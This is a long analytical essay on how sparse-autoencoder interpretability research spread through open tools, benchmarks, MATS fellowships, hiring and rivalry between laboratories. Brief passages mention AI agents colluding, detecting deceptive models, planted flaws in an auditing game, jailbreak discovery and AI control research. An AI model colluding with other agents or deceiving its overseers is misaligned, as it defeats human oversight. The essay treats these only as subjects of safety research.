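SAELens, from 2024, makes SAEs easy to load, as TransformerLens did for models. Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation shows how to load a Gemma Scope SAE with one command that specifies the release, layer and device. The library also trains new SAEs and comes with tutorials that run in a browser. SourcePulse's *SAELens* page lists 1,220 stars.

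Neuronpedia is a website for looking at latents. Johnny Lin and Bloom announced it in March 2024 as a platform for speeding up SAE research. A visitor can read the passages that activate a latent most, test it on new text, or amplify it and see how the model's answers change. All of this takes "no setup and no GPU", according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. Lin released the site's code and four terabytes of data in 2025 (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*), and the home page now offers more than five terabytes.

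Gemma Scope, mentioned above, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Its paper ends with Nanda's list of 25 open problems that the SAEs might help solve. A reader could pick one, such as how models add numbers or whether SAEs can help find new jailbreaks, and start the same day.

Its successor covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate one step of a model's computation instead of rebuilding its internal state. Google DeepMind (2025) says it stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the collection, which it believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

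According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the ARENA course for newcomers will switch to the new set of tools. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in the technical paper that they made Gemma Scope 2 "in response to a surge of recent work using SAEs". The first Gemma Scope contributed to that surge and so helped create demand for more tools. By May 2026, papers such as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) were using the new set.

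These counts are a poor measure of research. A star doesn't show whether somebody wrote a paper with the tool, and the terabytes measure only how much is available. The tools fit together unusually well, partly because the same few people made them. Bloom worked on TransformerLens, SAELens, Neuronpedia and the main benchmark, and helped DeepMind put Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia.

### A score to beat

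A ready-made project also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. For SAE designers this was usually reconstruction at a given sparsity, which they often reported as the share of the model's predictive ability that survives:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

*H*ₒᵣᵢ₉ is the prediction error of the untouched model, *H*\* is the error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real internal state, and *H*₀ is the error when zeros replace it. Suppose the error is 2 for the untouched model, 12 with zeros and 2.5 with an existing SAE, which therefore recovers 95% of the loss. A researcher who changes the penalty or the activation function and gets 2.4 at the same sparsity has recovered 96% and has something to publish.

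Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark SAEBench, list ten new designs, most guided by this trade-off, and use an extreme case to show what is wrong with it. An SAE with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate entry for every possible state, but nobody would learn anything from it. Lieberum and colleagues report something similar in practice, finding little difference when people rated how understandable the latents of three leading designs were.

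SAEBench replaced the single score with eight and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Testing one SAE takes an hour or two. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the old reconstruction score but much better at keeping separate concepts apart, and their advantage grew with SAE size. Someone judging by reconstruction alone would probably have dropped the design.

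But the new scores have problems too. Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* One of its measures, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents for one concept and checks that only that concept is affected. Chanin ran this five times on the same SAE, deleting 50 latents each time and changing only the random seed. The scores averaged 0.094 but varied so much that a rival SAE would need to score about 0.177 for a comparison of single runs to show a reliable difference. With 500 latents deleted, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained.

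Chanin also trained four similar variants of one design from three random seeds each. On many of the measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. This helps explain how a shared score can lead to papers without progress. If twenty teams each try a change that makes no difference, and compare one run of the new design with one run of the old, about ten will see an improvement. Other researchers then build on those variants.

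### Doable problems

Cancer research went through something similar in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura argued that so many laboratories took up the same approach at about the same time because they had received a standardised package of theory and technique. The theory was that cancer starts when certain normal genes, which became known as oncogenes, change. The techniques were new methods for cutting, copying and inserting DNA. Once manuals and commercial suppliers had made these methods routine, a laboratory could adopt them without inventing anything.

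In a 1987 paper on "doable" problems, Fujimura had described how such a package helps researchers. A problem is doable if the experiment works with the available tools, the laboratory has the people and money for it, and funders and other scientists want the answer. Normally someone has to work hard to meet all three conditions. With the package, much of that work was already done, so students could find thesis topics and laboratories could write convincing grant applications.

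In dictionary learning, the superposition hypothesis is the theory, and SAELens and Gemma Scope supply the technique. The list of 25 open problems goes further than Fujimura's package because it also includes the research questions. But the comparison fails when researchers want to change course. A cancer laboratory that had retrained its staff and bought new equipment had a lot to lose, whereas a student who has downloaded an SAE can simply delete it.

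Fujimura could explain the bandwagon without deciding whether the oncogene theory was true. The theory turned out to be very productive. For example, imatinib, a drug for one kind of leukaemia, works by blocking a protein that an oncogene makes. So an agenda can be good even if researchers join it because its problems are doable.

Fujimura's evidence does not show how much smaller the bandwagon would have been without the package. The economists Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern came closer to answering this kind of question in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), a study of biological resource centres. These centres store living materials such as cell cultures, check what they are and send them to any laboratory that orders them. Papers whose materials are in a centre get more citations, but that could be because the centres choose materials from important papers.

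To separate the two effects, Furman and Stern studied whole collections that moved into a large American bank for reasons unrelated to the quality of the papers, such as changes at the institution that had kept the collections. They compared citations before and after the move with citations to similar papers whose materials had not moved. After the move, citations rose by more than half in the lower estimates and more than doubled in the higher ones.

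This is good evidence that sharing materials causes follow-on work, though it measures citations, which include those from papers that refute the earlier result. Part of the effect may also come from resource centres testing that a culture is what its label says. Biologists had wasted years on cultures that HeLa cells, a fast-growing human line, had taken over unnoticed. Neuronpedia makes SAEs as easy to get as cells from a cell bank, but nobody can certify that a latent represents the concept in its description, because there is no list of true features to check it against.

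### Cheap refutations

The same tools also made it easier to produce the negative results on SAEs. Both of the main probing studies built on Gemma Scope, and without it few people outside the large laboratories could have run such tests on a model of that size.

Some of the tools invited criticism. The 25 open problems include whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts and how they compare with simpler ways of steering. Smith and colleagues remarked that anyone can type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia and see that the active latents don't seem to match a crisp explanation. Sharing methods also lets laboratories check one another's small claims. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind retested a technique from Anthropic's January notes for reviving latents that never activate. The technique did worse than the older method until the team changed how strongly they applied it.

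Open tools enlarge an agenda whether or not its method works, and they also help people find out sooner whether it does. Which effect comes first depends a lot on what the tool compares by default. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks, but the suite is meant to compare SAEs with one another, so one SAE always ranks first even if a probe beats them all. The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was one that SAEBench's maintainers had added later. It uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected for their largely negative paper.

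A shared tool can also spread its faults. The SAEs for chat models in the first Gemma Scope were trained on ordinary documents formatted as conversations, not on the model's real answers. DeepMind suspected the training data when its harmful-intent test went badly, and further training on real conversations helped. Everyone who had downloaded those SAEs had the same problem, so several discouraging results from one release are weaker evidence than the same number from SAEs trained by different groups. Gemma Scope 2 fixed the problem by training on the models' own replies.

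### The Jacobian lens

The same pattern appeared with a different method in July 2026, when Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in a post, *A global workspace in language models*, and a long paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns a model's internal state at a given layer into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

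It works by asking how a small change to the state at layer ℓ would alter the model's final state. The answer is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. The researchers computed it for a thousand prompts, at many positions in each, and averaged the results:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here **h** is the internal state, *t* is the position where the change happens and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. To read a state, the J-lens multiplies it by *J*ℓ and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns final states into scores for words. The older logit lens skips the multiplication. For example, suppose the final layer stores "Mars" along the direction (0, 1), but an earlier layer stores it along (1, 0). The logit lens gives an early state of (3, 0) a score of 0 for "Mars". If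 *J*ℓ swaps the two entries, the J-lens turns the state into (0, 3) and gives it a score of 3.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although they were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The paper also notes that the lens only finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, and that its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

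A stated weakness in a method that takes little compute makes a very good project. *JLence* is a version rebuilt from the description on an Apple laptop, in a few hundred lines of code. The later R-lens changes how the calculation passes backwards through the model so that errors build up less, and it gives clearer readouts in early layers. In October Anthropic presented the J++ lens, a fellowship project that includes the R-lens's improvement. It sorts internal states into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each one, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. Researchers can swap in each new lens without changing the rest of their code. Lenses of both kinds can be downloaded, and the J++ lens has a demonstration on Neuronpedia. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) had likewise announced code by its fellows and Decode Research, with a viewer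 on the same site.

Researchers soon applied the lens, using it in November to study collusion between AI agents, differences in a model's assistant persona across languages, and similarities between language and vision models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) already had a section on the lens.

The early evidence for the J-lens is better than it was for SAEs at the same stage. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that an outside team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and predicts that the lens will be useful but limited. The R-lens team also scored the lenses on questions with a known hidden step, which is a much better test than reconstruction because there is a right answer. For the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, for example, the lens should show "Mars". On two small, old GPT-2 models, though, a newcomer found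 that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at 33 of 34 layers. The cause may be the models' size, or that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

Most of these comparisons rank one lens against another, much as SAEBench ranked SAEs. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) published *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* in October because it was still unclear which properties of a feature make the lens pick it up. By the end of the month, two improved versions of the lens were available to download.

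## Fellowships and hiring

A student who can download an SAE still needs an income and an experienced researcher to talk to. Fellowships provide both for a few months and often lead to a job. The largest in AI safety is MATS, which began in 2021 with about five people, took 63 in the winter of 2023–24 and offered about 120 places for summer 2026. Its staff collect a lot of data on applicants and alumni, which makes it useful for studying how a fellowship can enlarge an agenda.

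Fellowships fairly clearly help agendas grow for reasons other than results. The stipend (about $4,800 a month in that winter cohort), the mentor and the line on a CV would attract people even if the method they studied there didn't work.

### How a topic reaches a fellow

MATS chooses mentors before it chooses fellows. For winter 2024–25, 12 advisers rated prospective mentors, and MATS chose largely by those ratings. The mentors then picked fellows, who often picked their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". It lets staff run a programme on subjects they don't know in depth, but several people have already narrowed a fellow's choice of topic before the fellow arrives. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows said they had total control over their research direction. Another quarter worked on an assigned topic or one from a list, and the rest fell in between.

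The winter 2023–24 cohort had 20 mentors, and its main phase lasted ten weeks. The median fellow got two hours a week of a mentor's time. Halfway through, fellows handed in a plan that named a risk from AI and explained how their project might reduce it, and at the end they gave ten-minute talks. Neel Nanda's trainees had started earlier, with a month of remote training that included lectures on SAEs and a reading group on *Towards Monosemanticity*. Thirty people began the training, and the ten who went on to the main phase continued the projects they had started in a two-week trial. So about one in six members of the cohort began the main phase with an interpretability project already under way.

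Fellows also want a paper. At the end of that winter, over 60% named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, explained why in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Kidd said that a fellowship without a good piece of finished work looks nice on a CV but often isn't enough, because employers look for an output with the person's name on it and a reference from somebody they trust. Papers help people get into the fellowship too. When MATS (2026) analysed its selection of fellows over five cohorts, publication record was the most consistent signal.

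### Questions that fit into ten weeks

A project suits a fellowship if the tools already exist and other people can tell at the end whether the fellow has an answer. According to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, the ideal application identifies a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and presents this clearly. Dictionary learning offers many projects of this kind, from comparing a new SAE design with an old one to finding which latents are active when a model gives a biased answer.

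Some research questions are a poor fit for fellowships. Finding out whether the superposition hypothesis is true could take a whole field many years. It is hard to test whether SAEs would expose a deceptive future model when no such model is available. Other work needs access that fellows lack. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that applying safety ideas to a company's live models means improving one behaviour without damaging others, such as coding or factual accuracy, and that nobody can study this from outside the company.

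Starting a new agenda is probably the kind of work least suited to a fellowship. For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS interviewed 31 senior people in the field in early 2024 and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors come up with new lines of work, Iterators run experiments quickly on existing ones, and Amplifiers mainly manage and communicate. MATS concluded that Connectors are hard to train in large numbers because they need long immersion and produce little along the way.

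A fellow's interests can differ from the field's. Suppose one project has an 80% chance of producing a paper worth 1 unit to the field, and another has a 20% chance of producing one worth 10. The second has a higher expected value for the field (2 units against 0.8), but a fellow who needs a paper to get a job would sensibly choose the first.

Ten weeks is short even for suitable questions. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, far fewer mentors said MATS had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought first-time mentors had hoped for more than the time allowed. Employers told MATS in 2025 that three-month projects were often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

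### Interpretability's share of the places

MATS has described its cohorts in different ways, so the figures below give only a rough trend. The January 2026 figure comes from Kidd's interview, and the summer 2026 count from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, where a stream means the fellows under one mentor or team. That count excludes Nanda's group, which selects its fellows separately.

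| Cohort | What the figure counts | Share on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About a fifth (mechanistic interpretability only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | Final presentations | 52% (mechanistic interpretability 37%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows, by their mentor's subject | 23% |
| January 2026 | The current programme | 26% |
| Summer 2026 | Streams doing empirical research | 8 of 34 |

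If the winter 2023–24 talks were evenly spread across the cohort, about 23 fellows were working on mechanistic interpretability. That was nearly half the number of full-time posts in the whole field, which Anthropic estimated at about 50.

MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, and its staff worried that too many mentors of one kind might unintentionally steer the field. In 2024, after the winter cohort, they decided to reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and take more people for evaluations, oversight and control (how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy). Their stated reason was that interpretability was over-represented, and they made the decision before the main negative results on sparse autoencoders.

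The change shows up in the next winter's selection. Prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to take 80. Interpretability had the most mentor applicants, but MATS accepted only seven of the 24 (29%), compared with 61% for oversight and control. Five of the 12 advisers worked on mechanistic interpretability, and if the committee had favoured that field, it would probably have accepted more of its applicants. The seven accepted mentors did get slightly larger groups, averaging 2.6 fellows each compared with about two across the programme.

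### Where the fellows went

In 2024, MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Since starting MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. When asked whether the publication would have happened without MATS, 78% said "possibly" or "probably" not.

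People who have stayed in a field are more likely to answer a survey about it. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said they were doing alignment research. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing so, to 90%, if all of them were. Even 36% is high for a programme lasting a few months. However, many fellows would have gone into the field anyway. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 cohort what they would otherwise have been doing, 37% said alignment research, with or without a mentor.

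By January 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows, and Kidd said about 80% of them had permanent jobs in AI safety, including independent researchers living on grants. A second alumni survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that this survey was also biased towards successful alumni, but the answers still suggest that fellows value credentials and contacts at least as much as what they learn. A reference helps an employer judge whether a person works well, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the method they worked on is any good.

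### What employers wanted

Anthropic hired ten people for its interpretability team in 2023, so most of the 17 it had by April 2024 were probably new. The company expected the team to keep growing substantially into 2025 and said it was publishing its plans to help people considering a career in the field. A newcomer reading this could reasonably conclude that one employer strongly committed to dictionary learning would offer a large share of the new jobs. In a comment on MATS's 2024 interviews, a team member said the team saw managers as its most important hires because a lack of them was likely to limit its growth.

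Other employers also wanted people for work already under way. In the 2024 interviews, the big laboratories' safety teams most wanted experienced Iterators to clear a backlog of experiments. Small organisations had typically grown up around one founder's idea and had very little use for a second person with ideas of their own. Funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new ones. A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair, since a survey of where the jobs are can't show which agendas the field lacks.

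Another commenter suggested that if 100 people were already working on interpretability, they would have solved most of the easy problems. One of the report's writers replied that many interviewees wanted dozens more Iterators, and that most agendas could absorb over 100 if they had enough managers. This is a good argument about employers' needs, but a team has a backlog of experiments whether or not its method is sound, and a method that keeps giving puzzling results may well have a longer backlog.

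MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews and found that the preference for Iterators remained strong. Teams had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired cautiously and relied heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. MATS thinks this is why fellowships have become such an important hiring route. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine work of running experiments.

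*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best estimate of the total workforce: about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The figures are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. They are probably too low, since each revision has raised the figures for earlier years. One reader inferred that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher.

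The ten organisations it classifies under interpretability have 122 full-time equivalents, including 40 at Anthropic. That is a lot more than 50 posts, but the two counts use different definitions, and Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers appear in another category. The more telling figure is that 57 of the 122 work at organisations founded in 2024, such as Goodfire and Transluce, which already existed when the main tests of SAEs on practical tasks came out in early 2025.

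### An invented example of the loop

Former fellows can go on to choose new fellows. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow who runs the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has since been a MATS mentor and one of the advisers who rate other mentors. Jesse Hoogland, another former fellow, became director of the interpretability organisation Timaeus and mentored in the winter of 2023–24. Mentors can also use MATS to staff their own projects. Vanessa Kosoy reported having "got a researcher hired to work on my research agenda" through an earlier cohort.

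This example, with invented numbers, shows how an agenda can grow in this way without any new results. Agendas A and B are equally promising and have 32 full-time posts each. One company then doubles the posts in A because its founders like the idea. Every year, one in eight post-holders mentors four fellows, and half of the fellows get a new post in their mentor's agenda. Nobody leaves.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
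|---|---|---|
| Posts after the company's expansion | 64 | 32 |
| Mentors | 8 | 4 |
| Fellows | 32 | 16 |
| Fellows who get a post | 16 | 8 |
| Posts one year later | 80 | 40 |
| Posts two years later | 100 | 50 |

The company's one-off decision created 32 extra posts for A, and the loop increased that lead to 50 posts over two years. Both agendas grow by 25% a year, so an outsider who compared only growth rates would rank them equally, while one who counted papers or people would think A was twice as good.

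Suppose a test in the first year shows that A's method works badly, and employers respond by hiring a quarter of A's fellows instead of half. A still grows, from 64 posts to 72. The first sign of the employers' response would be slower growth, which few outsiders would notice.

The loop also depends on job openings. If employers had opened only six posts in A that year, 26 of its 32 fellows would have had to look for work elsewhere, however good their papers were. A fellowship also weakens the loop if it deliberately limits an agenda's share of mentors, as MATS did.

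Fellowship selection can strengthen an agenda. For summer 2026, MATS based half of each empirical research applicant's total score on research skills. It multiplied that half by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with 8 out of 10 on everything would score 8 with direct experience and 6.4 with distant experience. Interpretability mentors also seemed to care more about relevant experience than other mentors did. In MATS's statistical model, an applicant one standard deviation higher on the adjusted research score had about 2.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream, compared with 1.3 times for control and oversight and 1.1 times for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Interpretability streams ranked only 41 applicants, so the estimates are rough. The preference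 is reasonable for a mentor who has ten weeks with a fellow, but it favours people who have already joined the agenda.

### Vacancies or results?

If results drive growth, people should arrive after good evidence and leave after bad evidence, whereas if vacancies drive it, they should go where the posts and mentors are and keep coming until these close. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because employers look at results too. Anthropic would presumably have hired fewer people if its SAEs had found nothing, and in April 2024 it already had work that it published in May. A vacancy is therefore some evidence that a method works, although a company with a long backlog will often keep hiring after disappointing results. If a company would expand a team 80% of the time when the method works and 50% of the time when it doesn't, new posts should raise an outsider's estimate that the method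 works only from 20% to about 29%.

The timing at MATS doesn't show whether results caused the growth in interpretability. The share of projects on mechanistic interpretability rose from about a fifth to 37% between summer 2023 and the following winter, and *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in between. But Anthropic was also hiring during those months, and MATS had taken on 16 new mentors. The share fell the next winter after MATS made a decision about the programme's balance. Interpretability's share stayed at about a quarter after the poor SAE results of early 2025. This is only weak evidence for the vacancy explanation, because fellows can abandon SAEs and remain in interpretability, as Nanda's team largely did.

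Employers' preferences are better evidence that vacancies affect which agendas grow. Several groups with money told MATS that they wanted more people on existing lines of work, and fellows knew that they needed a paper and a reference to get those jobs. Newcomers responding to these incentives would have joined established agendas whatever they thought of the results. Most interviewees weren't talking about SAEs in particular, though, so this explains why large agendas stay large better than it explains why dictionary learning became a large agenda.

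### A negative result from inside a fellowship

Kantamneni and colleagues did their largely negative study of SAE probes as part of MATS. The two lead authors were at MIT, and Nanda was the main senior author. If fellowships mainly rewarded loyalty to an agenda, its most damaging test would be unlikely to come from a fellowship.

The project suited a fellowship well. The SAEs were available to download, and the team had already collected the datasets for other purposes. They could also check a specific claim from October 2024, when Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. That comparison used only one dataset. It also combined information across a passage by taking the largest value of each entry in the model's internal state, which Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly for ordinary probes. The work was easy to divide between the two lead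 authors, with one handling the SAE methods and the other running the baselines.

This suggests that the fellowship format favors questions with clear answers more than it favors positive results. A careful negative paper earns a fellow a publication and a reference just as a positive one does, at least if the mentor wants to know the truth. It may be riskier under a mentor whose reputation depends on the method, and this one paper can't show how often that happens. Tests like this paper's were still rare in February 2025, even though fellows had been working on SAEs for more than a year.

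### Papers from outside the loop

The second test is whether the people in the loop wrote most of the new papers. They didn't, at least at the main machine-learning conferences. One dataset used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026 by title and abstract, which identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. A second pass searched the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgements in the full texts for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders.

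In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text (about 16%) had one. So papers with a link account for only about 15% of the growth between those two years. The search probably misses about a tenth of the links, but correcting for this would only raise the 2026 share to about 17%.

When each paper is counted once, under the organisation that seems to have led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers (only 2% of the total), just ahead of the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). This method favours fellowships, because a mention in the acknowledgements is enough to count a paper as theirs. For example, a study by Kantamneni and colleagues counts as a MATS paper although its lead authors were at MIT. When an organisation is credited with every paper that has at least one of its authors, the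 companies lead, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

Counting only conference papers underestimates what fellowships produce, because the dataset leaves out workshop papers, preprints and forum posts. The forum posts matter most, because LessWrong was the most common place for MATS alumni to publish. The loop may therefore explain much of the growth in full-time safety jobs and forum research, but it can't directly explain most of the growth in conference papers.

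Some of those other authors are probably in a similar loop, in which a doctoral student often works on the supervisor's topic, needs papers to get a post and later supervises students in turn. Others may have taken up safety topics because of a fellow's paper or tool, without any contact with a fellowship. The attribution data can't show either route and contains little information on money from general science funders. Among the tracked philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers and the next, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten. Open Philanthropy was also one of MATS's main donors, so a change in its priorities would affect both fellows' places and part of the funding for researchers outside the programme.

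## Competition between laboratories

Competition drives growth when a laboratory enlarges an agenda because a rival is working on it. In the invented example of the fellowship loop, one company doubled its posts in agenda A because its founders liked the idea. Suppose a second company hires people for A because the first one has. The second company may want to protect its reputation, attract recruits who find the topic exciting, sell something its rival would otherwise sell alone, or avoid missing a breakthrough.

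The fear of missing a breakthrough depends partly on evidence. Suppose sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a 10% chance of working and would be worth 50 units to a laboratory if they did, while another project has a 40% chance of a result worth 20. The expected gains are 5 and 8, so the laboratory picks the other project. Then a rival starts on SAEs, and the laboratory estimates that it would lose 40 units in customers and staff if SAEs worked and it didn't have them. The other project is now worth 8 − 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the laboratory switches to SAEs, which are still worth 5. A laboratory that knew SAEs couldn't work would have no such fear and would not switch.

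Reputation and recruitment depend much less on whether the method works. If students are excited about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a laboratory that publishes on them will get more applications whether or not the method works, at least until the students hear about the disappointing test results.

Rivalry is easy to confuse with other reasons for two laboratories to do the same thing. They may arrive independently at the same idea because they face the same problem and have read the same papers. One may replicate the other's experiment to check it, or adopt the other's method because its published results are good. To tell whether competition was the reason, one can ask whether the laboratory would still have done the work if the same results had come from a university group with no competing business.

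### The order of release

The three large laboratories released their SAE work within about ten months of one another. For each step, the table lists what outsiders should expect to see if a laboratory was following the others, and what they should expect if it arrived at the work independently.

| Step | If the laboratory was copying | If it arrived by its own route | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
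| Anthropic, October 2023: SAEs on a one-layer model | It takes up the idea after others show that it works | It is already stuck on the problem, and others find the same tool at about the same time | Own route |
| Google DeepMind, spring 2024: a progress update | The work follows October 2023 and borrows Anthropic's techniques | The work starts earlier or uses different techniques | Copying, mostly as replication |
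| Anthropic, May 2024: SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet | It changes its plans after a rival's release | It takes the next step in its own plan | Own route |
| OpenAI, June 2024: an SAE on GPT-4 | The work starts after a rival's paper and uses a similar recipe | The work starts earlier or fills a gap that the laboratory had noticed | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, summer 2024: Gemma Scope | It matches its rivals with SAEs for its main commercial model | It does something that suits its own position | Own route, after following Anthropic into SAEs |

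Anthropic seems to have started its SAE work independently. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei recalls that the company began studying language models in 2021, found that most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated things, and was stuck for a while. It then discovered "in parallel with others" that SAEs, an existing technique from signal processing, could find cleaner concepts. The underlying idea of superposition was also available to everyone, since Amodei traces it to a 2016 paper and older mathematical work. But he was describing his own company, and the interim report on SAEs had been public for almost ten months by October 2023, so Anthropic's team may have learned something from it. Either way, rivalry is unlikely to explain this first step, because no other large laboratory had yet released SAE work.

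Google DeepMind clearly followed Anthropic. In spring 2024, its interpretability team published an update that gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic science on them. The team took the update's format from Anthropic's monthly updates, which it called "excellent", and tested several of Anthropic's suggestions. From Anthropic's February list, it adopted only one setting for the training algorithm. It also published its repair of Anthropic's method for reviving dead latents. A rival might have wanted to report that the method had done badly, but would have had less reason to share the repair.

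In the update, the team did not explain why it had chosen SAEs. In December 2025 it gave a technical reason, writing that it had hoped for a readable description of any internal state. Nanda had also worked under Olah at Anthropic before joining DeepMind, so a shared outlook could explain the choice without any rivalry.

OpenAI's research cannot have been a reaction to Anthropic's announcement, although its release followed so soon afterward that it looks the most like a race. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) presented new training methods and new measures of quality, which take much longer than a few weeks to develop. On the day of the release, Willison described it in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* as a similar result to the one Anthropic had announced a few weeks before. He also noted that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and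 Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the past month.

OpenAI could still have been reacting to Anthropic's first paper, published eight months earlier. Its stated reason, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, was that a large model represents so many concepts that an SAE must be huge to cover them, and nobody had shown that earlier methods scaled well. A laboratory with plenty of computing power would be well placed to do that work. But OpenAI also claimed better returns to scale than earlier techniques, as a competitor would want to. Someone at OpenAI may have brought the publication forward after seeing Anthropic's, but there is no public evidence of this.

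Moving from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet was the obvious next experiment for Anthropic, even without a rival. Copying also explains Gemma Scope poorly, because DeepMind used a great deal of computing power to train SAEs for its small open models and released them for free, when it could have trained a single impressive one for Gemini. The release did attract researchers' attention, so DeepMind may still have been competing for that attention rather than to build the largest SAE.

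### Why motives are hard to document

A company has little reason to admit that it is following a rival, so its silence is only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose a laboratory motivated by rivalry would leave rivals out of its public explanation 90% of the time, and a laboratory with other motives would always leave them out. An outsider who thought rivalry was 50% likely should lower that only to about 47% after reading an explanation that didn't mention rivals.

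Staff moves also make it harder to tell whether a laboratory copied an idea or reached it independently. Jeff Wu co-wrote OpenAI's paper, and by January 2025 he was listed as an Anthropic employee on a paper by Sharkey and colleagues. Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind were co-authors of that paper, so researchers at competing companies were also writing together. Ideas can spread through staff moves or joint work even if no company fears another.

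Rivalry may have influenced how laboratories worked on SAEs more than their decision to start. In his talk on the DeepMind team's change of direction, Nanda recalled that in early 2024 the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity had at least given the team a number to improve. At about the same time, OpenAI was reporting better scaling, and DeepMind promised in its update a new design that did moderately better on the trade-off. A shared score makes it easy for laboratories to compare themselves, and they could try to beat each other on it without asking whether it mattered, although a team working alone could have made the same mistake.

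### Amodei's appeal to his competitors

Amodei's essay shows much more directly that a laboratory's leader wanted competition to expand interpretability research. He wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" and aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, sooner than the five to ten years he allowed for his "MRI for AI".

The earlier date seems to reflect the need for the tools more than progress on them. Amodei thought AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable not to know how such systems work. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. His argument is about the importance of the problem, not about any particular method.

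Amodei did give evidence of progress. Anthropic had traced some of the steps by which a model answers a question, such as going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and interpretability tools had helped some teams find a planted flaw in the auditing game. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might have a billion or more, which would make that perhaps 3% at best. The essay does not mention the tests earlier that year in which SAEs lost to ordinary probes.

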